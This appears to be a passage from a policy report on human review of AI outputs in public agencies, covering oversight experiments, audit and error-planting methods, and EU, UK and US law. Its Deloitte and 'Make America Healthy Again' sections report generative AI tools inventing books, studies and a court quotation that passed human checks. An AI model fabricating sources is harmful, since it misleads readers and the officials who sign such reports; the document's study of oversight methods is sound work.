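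A safeguard should do the opposite, but the students had little chance of doing better. They saw only a short profile, and nothing in it showed when an estimate was far off. A public body puts its reviewers in the same position if it gives them only the facts the software has already used.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done more sums or repaid more.

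A third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use sex or nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

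The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without advice, they had favoured women slightly. The fair model removed this bias but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic model turned the slight preference for women into a bias against them and increased discrimination against Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own account, concludes from these results that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

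The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion, but the reviewers did weaken the generic model's influence. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They ignored so much of the advice that they earned no more than people without it, although most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. This aversion reduced both the harm from the biased model and the benefit from the fair one.

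The researchers also deliberately gave these professionals the same facts as the models. The 13 who were interviewed said they could add most by judging an applicant's particular circumstances, which the experiment did not let them do.

A more recent experiment also found that people's hiring choices mirrored biased advice. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington asked people to pick three of five candidates for interview, four of whom were equally well qualified. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias, and set its level using their own study of three common AI systems. The test therefore shows how people respond to a biased list, but not whether they would catch an error in a long passage written by an LLM.

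### Comparing the pair with the better partner

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

People did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The average gap was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. If results followed a bell curve, the pair's average would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

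The pair's success depended on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |
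| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |

The AI got 27% of answers wrong on both the bird and hotel review tasks. People working with the AI got only 10% wrong on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, they got 31% wrong. If they corrected half of the AI's errors there, they must also have changed about 24% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

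Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

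The paper is a preprint. Its scores mix accuracy with other measures such as speed, so a gain of 0.53 does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. It included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes time, many of them probably used models that are now out of date.

The right comparison depends on what the public body wants to know. If the law requires a person to decide, the body should compare that person's work with and without the AI. On average, the AI helps. If the body claims that reviewers make an automated system safer, it has to compare the system with and without reviewers. On average, reviewers make the results worse when the system is better at the task than they are.

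These are averages over very different tasks, and a public body can change how its own reviewers work.

### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's answer cannot anchor on it. The people who checked CAT's themes may have anchored on them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is sceptical about most forms of human review but counts deciding first among the promising ones. He cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice.

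Human review can greatly reduce errors if the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently. They agree on 82% of cases, and only about one in 80 of the agreed answers is wrong. If a second person with the same error rate decides the other 18%, the final error rate is 2.8%.

In practice, the reviewer and the machine will make some of the same mistakes, because a confusing file can mislead both. The reviewer also has to do the whole job, so the machine saves no time. A person who has already committed to an answer may stick to it even when the machine is right, which would raise *f*. The method therefore suits decisions that are quick to make but have serious consequences, such as whether to investigate a call about a child. For long files, an office could use the method on a random sample, which would also show how often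 its staff are wrong without the machine.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another option is to have people review only the cases where the machine's output is least certain. Suppose the machine gets 500 of an office's 10,000 cases wrong, and the 2,000 least certain cases contain 350 of those errors. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs.

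| Cases reviewed | Errors nobody reviewed | Errors reviewers missed | Right outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 2,000 at random | 400 | 40 | 38 | 478 |
| All 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| The 2,000 least certain | 150 | 140 | 33 | 323 |

Reviewing a fifth of the outputs leaves fewer errors than reviewing them all. In the other 8,000, reviewers would correct 90 of the 150 errors but make 157 correct outputs wrong.

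The benefit depends on two assumptions. The first is that the machine's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. It did when GPT-4o labelled police narratives, but much less so for CAT's labels or for questions about the effects of policies. The second is that reviewers do as well on uncertain cases as on others, but uncertain cases may be hard for people too. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors in the 2,000 cases, the total would be 393, about the same as for reviewing everything.

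Direct evidence for dividing work in this way is limited but encouraging. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence. The newer analysis found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison was exploratory, because those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

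Routing cases by confidence also leaves the machine's high-confidence mistakes unreviewed. If the machine refused a claim with high confidence, no reviewer would see it. An office can reduce the harm by sending every refusal to a person, whatever the confidence level, and by auditing a random sample of the rest.

### Random audits

In a random audit, a second person decides a sample of cases without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should come from all the cases, including those that skipped review. The office can then compare the three answers to estimate *e*, *c* and *f* on real work.

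An audit estimates *f* much more precisely than *c* because the estimate of *f* comes from the right outputs, which far outnumber the errors. Suppose the office reviews all 10,000 cases and audits 400. With an error rate of 5%, the sample contains about 20 of the machine's errors and 380 right outputs. If the reviewers caught 12 of the 20 errors, the best estimate of *c* is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

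To audit their AI agents, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI model from a different company recheck the figures the agents had extracted from 30 papers. It found no incorrect averages, spreads or sample sizes, but with a sample that small, nearly 10% of all the papers could still contain such an error. The researchers acknowledge that the auditing model might make the same mistakes as the agents. They also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but call this a sanity check because they were not independent.

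Audits may also improve the reviewers' work. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, so reviewers might take more care if they know that someone may recheck a case. An office could test this by telling only some of its reviewers about the audits.

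For some decisions, however, the auditor's judgement is only a second opinion. If two experienced social workers disagree about whether a child is safe at home, the one acting as auditor isn't necessarily right.

### Planting errors

An office can get a better estimate of *c* by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

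Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. If the office handles 10,000 cases and the machine gets 5% of them wrong, reviewers will miss about 40% of the 500 real errors, or about 200. Allowing for chance in the test, the number could be from about 155 to 250. An ordinary audit would need around 2,000 cases to include 100 errors.

The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. An office that plants absurd dates and misspelt names will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It could instead collect real errors from past audits and reuse them in the same proportions. These should include both large and small errors, since the ETH students were worse at correcting large ones. Omissions are easy to plant. For example, an evaluator could take a correct summary of Mr Doyle's file, delete the sentence about his daughter's hospital stay,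 and record whether a supervisor notices that he will have nobody to give him his insulin.

Reviewers may also behave differently during the test. The 100 planted errors would raise the error rate from 5% to about 6%, which should make little difference, but a test in which half the outputs are wrong would probably make reviewers more suspicious than usual. They would also be more alert if they knew the week of the test.

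A test with only planted errors cannot measure *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch all 100 planted errors, so the test also needs outputs known to be correct. If reviewers changed 20 of 400 correct outputs, *f* would be 5%. With an initial error rate (*e*) of 5% and a catch rate (*c*) of 60%, the error rate after review would be 6.75%, and the office would know that its reviewers were adding more errors than they removed.

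Planting errors in live cases is risky because someone could act on an error before the office removes it. Using copies of closed cases is safer, but staff may recognise them or take them less seriously than live cases.

### Time for each case

A reviewer with two minutes cannot read a 50-page transcript, even if the office's policy requires it. But giving reviewers more time for each case means reviewing fewer cases or hiring more people.

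Suppose the office with 10,000 cases and 500 errors has 1,000 hours for review, enough to spend six minutes on every case or half an hour on each of 2,000 cases. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of the errors in the cases they check if they spend six minutes on each, and 70% if they spend half an hour.

- Six minutes on every case catches 150 errors.
- Half an hour on 2,000 random cases, which contain 100 errors, catches 70.
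- Half an hour on the 2,000 least certain cases, which contain 350 errors, catches 245.

In this example, longer reviews are worthwhile only if the office can tell which cases need them. The office can replace the invented percentages with its own by giving some reviewers six minutes and others half an hour to find the same planted errors.

Extra time helps only if reviewers have evidence to check. The ETH students could have studied a short profile for hours without learning why the model's estimate was wrong. If the test shows that *c* hardly rises with more time, the office should give reviewers better evidence, such as the original documents or a phone call with the claimant.

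### Authority to override

To correct errors, reviewers need at least the authority to override the AI's outputs. But that authority also lets them replace correct outputs with wrong ones. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

Agencies often require reviewers to give a written reason, or get a supervisor's approval, before overriding the machine. This discourages careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree with the machine than to correct it. Suppose the rule lowers the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override from 5% to 2%, and the share of wrong outputs that they correct from 60% to 50%. If the machine gets 10% of cases wrong, the error rate after review falls from 8.5% to 6.8%. If it gets 30% wrong, the error rate rises from 15.5% to 16.4%. The rule therefore suits accurate machines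 better than poor ones. Green lists both requirements among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine would remove the incentive to agree, but reviews would take longer. The reason should name a fact that someone can check, such as "the payslip for March is in the file". The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the machine. An agency could tell reviewers to override it when they have relevant information it lacked, and to reconsider when they only weigh the same facts differently.

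A target number of overrides is a poor way to judge human review. Green notes that official guidance in Europe warns against people agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decision then becomes effectively automated. But if an algorithm gets 5% of cases wrong, perfect reviewers would override only 5% of its outputs. Reviewers required to override 15% would override at least 10 correct outputs in every 100 cases.

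### Green's case against oversight rules

Green doubts that better design can fully solve these problems. He examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone click "approve". The second assumes that people know when to override, but the research he reviews suggests they often accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In one study, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The third approach is not clearly defined, and the explanations that some of the documents recommend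 can make people trust wrong advice more.

Green's larger objection is that such rules make a bad algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, partly because they could depart from it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that changes no decisions has no purpose, and if it does change them, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. He adds that oversight rules let senior officials and suppliers blame the reviewer for a system they chose.

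Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and give evidence that the planned form of human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it was untrustworthy or violated basic rights.

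The best reply is that approving a system in advance cannot protect people from errors in individual cases. A panel can examine average error rates, but it will not know that a particular claimant's payslips are missing or that two people with the same name share a record. Nor can it foresee a fault that begins after approval, such as the one in Allegheny County, where screeners caught many of the wrong scores. Green mentions the Allegheny evidence but gives it little weight compared with the studies in which people did badly.

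Later evidence also suggests that he is too pessimistic about people's judgement. The 2024 meta-analysis found that people improved on the AI when they were better than it at the task, and in Dane County the judges required bail needlessly less often than the score would have on its own. In many of the experiments with discouraging results, reviewers had no information beyond what the machine had. Caseworkers often have more, and can use it if their employer gives them time.

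The reply does not justify the rules that Green criticises, because most of them do not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. Green does not want to abolish human review, so the two positions are compatible. An agency could first test the system on closed cases, using planted errors and outputs known to be correct. When it asks for approval, it could publish the software's error rate (*e*), the share of errors reviewers catch (*c*) and the share of correct outputs they wrongly change (*f*). If the software got 10% of cases wrong and reviewers caught 60% of the errors, the approving body could require *f* to stay well below 6.7%, the level at which reviewers would introduce as many errors as they corrected. It could also require a new test whenever the supplier changed the model, because reviewers who improve the results of a poor model may worsen those of a better one.

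## Recording, disclosing and answering for the conclusion

An agency that gets its system approved in advance, as Green proposes, still has to answer for individual decisions. Suppose a benefits office suspends a man's housing payments after its software flags his claim, and he appeals four months later. The caseworker who approved the suspension has handled thousands of claims since and doesn't remember his. The supplier has updated the model, and another department has corrected the address that triggered the flag. If the office kept no record, it can't tell him why it stopped his money, and a tribunal can't determine whether the mistake lay in the data, the model or the review.

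### What to keep

| Record | What someone can find out from it later |
|---|---|
| Data version: a dated copy of the facts the model used | Whether the model had the wrong address |
| Model and prompt: the exact version, settings and instructions | Whether an update or a leading question changed the result |
| Output: the score or text as it appeared to the reviewer | Whether the office is now defending what the reviewer actually saw |
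| Review: what the reviewer opened, changed and decided, with times and reasons | Whether anyone considered evidence in the man's favour |
| Sources: the document and passage behind each claim | Whether the evidence exists and supports the claim |

The office should save the output even if it has saved the model version and prompt, because an LLM may not produce the same text again and a supplier may withdraw an old version. A simple score is easier to reconstruct. De-Arteaga and colleagues could work out years later what Allegheny County's faulty scores should have been, because the underlying records survived.

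Reviewers should write down their reasons when they decide, not after an appeal arrives. But twenty seconds of writing, which is trivial in a half-hour review, takes up a third of a one-minute review.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks EU institutions whether they record and analyse every override, and whether they audit a sample of decision logs that includes both positive and negative outcomes. An office needs both because a log of overrides contains only the cases in which a reviewer objected, so finding the errors that reviewers approved requires checking the other decisions too.

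A complete record lets someone compare an LLM's sentence with its source, but it doesn't explain why the LLM wrote that sentence. The office should keep the record at least until the appeal deadline has passed, but can't justify keeping it for ever because it contains personal data.

### Deloitte's invented references

Australia's employment department, DEWR, hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or other requirements. Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, delivered in June 2025, lists a review of academic literature among its methods. The footnote to that item cites a nonexistent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford.

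Deloitte's full report, dated 4 July, cited the same book at least six times. It also attributed a made-up quotation to a judge in *Amato*, a 2019 case about Robodebt. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that Deloitte had cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order as the source of the quotation, but the order has no paragraphs with those numbers. A welfare academic noticed the false references, and a journalist asked about them on 22 August.

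Deloitte has admitted that AI caused errors in the references. In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), it explains that staff gave generative AI tools a full list of sources and some draft citations to complete and format. Staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. AI therefore very likely invented the quotation too, but Deloitte doesn't say so directly in the letter.

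DEWR had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. Deloitte claimed in a letter that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR denied this in a reply it later released (DEWR, 2025), and HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte withdrew the claim. DEWR asked for A$97,587 back from a contract worth about A$440,000, and Paoli (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

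People at both Deloitte and DEWR had checked the report before its release. Deloitte said that its staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. It later apologised and accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). Three days before the final version, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and page layout, all of them broken links or page numbers. The official noticed details as small as stray spaces in web addresses, but did not ask in the list whether any of the sources existed.

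Searching for each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books and articles. The report had about 140 footnotes, so at five minutes each the search would have taken about 12 hours. DEWR did this check after the journalist's enquiry, in a table that marked each reference "Accurate" or "Review required". To check the quotation, someone needed to open the court order.

The table also shows the limits of such a check. It marks the same article as needing review in one footnote and as accurate in another. It passes a reference whose web address ends with DEWR's domain name repeated three times, each followed by "+2", which looks like residue from a chatbot's citations. Even a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited a legal scholar's article, under a false title, to support a recommendation that the article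 seemed to argue against. Deloitte called this objection misguided, and nobody could settle the disagreement without reading the article.

The corrections also raise doubt about the evidence behind the original claims. Deloitte replaced all six citations of the invented book, which had given various page numbers, with citations of a single chapter in a real book, without page numbers. Christopher Rudge, the academic who exposed the errors, told reporters that Deloitte had replaced some false references with five or more real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims had not rested on particular evidence. Deloitte maintains that the changes don't affect its findings. If its staff had recorded the source of each claim as they wrote it, they could have shown what the findings were based on.

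The revised report discloses the AI tool that DEWR had approved for analysing code but, according to HCAMag, not the tools that Deloitte used on the citations, so readers aren't told about the AI that caused the errors. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the official page for the report, says that a further corrected version replaced the revised report in February 2026.

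### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a US presidential commission chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that the report cited at least seven studies that did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the lead author of one, said she had not written it.

AI's part is less certain here than in Deloitte's case. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's products attach to citations. This is strong evidence that someone used such a product to find or format references, but it doesn't prove that the product invented the seven studies or show whether it drafted any of the argument. The White House described the errors as formatting problems and referred questions about AI to the health department, which corrected the references and said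 the substance was unchanged. Saved prompts and outputs would have shown what AI contributed.

The report had 522 footnotes, so one person spending five minutes on each could have looked up every title in just over a week. That would have caught the seven studies that don't exist, but not the real ones that the report misdescribed. One researcher told NOTUS that the report used her study as evidence about children's sleep, although she had studied college students. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to compare each claim with at least the summary of the study it cited.

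Both reports, and the West Midlands Police report with the invented football match, went out under the names of people who could have asked to see the source passage for any claim.

### Sixty flags an hour under EU law

For decisions about individuals, it also matters legally whether a person really took part. Suppose a caseworker reviews 60 fraud flags an hour. For each one she sees a risk score and the facts behind it, but not the claimant's file. If she clicks "approve", the office suspends the payment. She is allowed to reject flags but seldom does.

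Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefit clearly has such effects. It is less clear whether only opening an investigation does.

Article 22 may still apply to the decision even though the caseworker clicks to confirm it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, interprets "solely" in that article to mean without meaningful human intervention. The authority's final guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The caseworker sees only what the algorithm used,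 so she would probably fail this test even if she had ten minutes for each flag.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

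The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. A benefits office that calculates its own scores is in a different position, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well if its staff approve nearly every flag. A high approval rate would not settle the question on its own, but the office would need to show that the caseworker could have recognised a wrong flag.

A decision that counts as automated can still be lawful. Article 22 allows such decisions when a national or EU law authorises them and protects people's rights and interests, and a benefits office would normally need such a law. Article 22 also allows them when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires them. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

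The claimant can also ask how the system reached its result. In a 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data, and that sending them a complicated formula is not enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, so an office needs to check which wording is in force.

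Permission to reject a flag means little if managers discourage staff from using it. EDPS describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

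### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

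The software behind the 60 flags might well comply with Article 14. It could display a warning about automation bias and a prominent "reject" button, but neither would give the caseworker more time. The office would have more trouble with Article 26, because a minute per flag without the file is hard to describe as support. However, the Act sets no minimum time, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws do too little to address the quality of human oversight.

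Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the man whose housing payments stopped asked for one, and the log contained only a score and the word "approved", the office could explain the software's part in the decision but not the caseworker's. Users of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short if he finds out late or the appeal takes a year.

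None of this helps him yet, because an amending law in 2026 postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems of this kind, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same definition of high risk, so he probably can't rely on it much sooner. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

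EDPS offers more practical tests, although it says its checklist is not a formal measure of compliance. It asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It doesn't suggest a maximum, but it mentions auditing 10% of the logs as an example. At 60 flags an hour, the caseworker reviews 420 in a seven-hour day, so a 10% audit would mean rechecking 42. If a proper recheck with the file took half an hour, the office would need three auditors for every caseworker.

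### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made meaningful human involvement a legal test in the UK, and most of its data protection changes took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

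The caseworker would probably fail this test too, since she has only the profile. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out in June 2025 to revise its guidance on automated decisions. Its earlier guidance on AI said that reviewers must not rubber-stamp a recommendation, but should weigh it against other factors and have the authority and competence to reject it. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

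Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The Act generally allows significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The office could therefore suspend payments automatically and offer a human review afterwards, instead of pretending that the caseworker decides. That might be more honest, and the reviewer could spend longer on each case because only some people would ask for a review. But people who don't understand the letter may never ask, and those who ask could miss their rent while they wait.

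Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. An office that handles disability benefits would need explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. It would probably have to keep a person meaningfully involved or find a specific law that lets it automate the decision.

### US rules for high-impact uses

US federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on someone's rights or safety, including their access to government benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance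 to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

The 60 flags an hour would almost certainly count as high-impact, because the caseworker has little else to base her decision on. An advantage of the "principal basis" test is that the office can't escape the rules by adding a person who merely clicks. The agency largely decides whether her oversight is suitable, and the memo sets no limit on the number of cases.

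The memo binds federal agencies, but states run many benefits, including most of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Claimants also have a constitutional right to due process, which generally entitles them to notice of a decision, the reasons for it and a hearing before a person, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban explain. The caseworker's speed doesn't breach these rights, but a notice that gives only a score as the reason probably would. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that agencies using algorithms often fail to meet these duties. Some withhold details on the grounds that they are the supplier's intellectual property, and hearing officers often defer to the system.

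### Public registers and what agencies should disclose

People can challenge a system more easily if they know it exists. The UK government publishes descriptions of its algorithmic tools in a register under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Departments have added more since, but no complete list of their tools exists, so nobody can calculate what share the register covers. The requirement does not apply to councils and police forces, though they may publish records voluntarily. Departments can withhold details that would, for example, help people evade fraud checks.

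An accurate entry can also mislead. The office with 60 flags an hour could truthfully state that a caseworker reviews every flag. Readers would learn much more if the office had to publish the average time per review, the share of flags reviewers reject and the share of planted errors they catch. Entries go out of date too, as the US health department's 2024 description of its vaccine-report tool did within a year.

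Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask benefits agencies for a public inventory that explains each system's performance and known faults in plain language, and in every language the community speaks. They want the people whose claims these systems affect to have formal powers, at least to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. They think a standard 30-day comment period may be too short for a system that took years to build.

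They also want agencies to log when and how staff intervene. If the number of overrides suddenly drops, managers should find out whether the model has improved or, for example, someone has told staff to work faster. Agencies should not reward staff for speed. Front-line workers shouldn't have to correct the same error case by case when a manager could have the software fixed.

Their most demanding suggestion is that agencies consider deciding in the claimant's favour whenever they can't review cases in time. The office would then keep paying until a caseworker had read the file, so a shortage of reviewers would cost the agency money rather than leave claimants unable to pay their rent. The office would go on paying some fraudulent claims and might have trouble recovering the money, but 86% of the people flagged in the earlier fraud example were honest.
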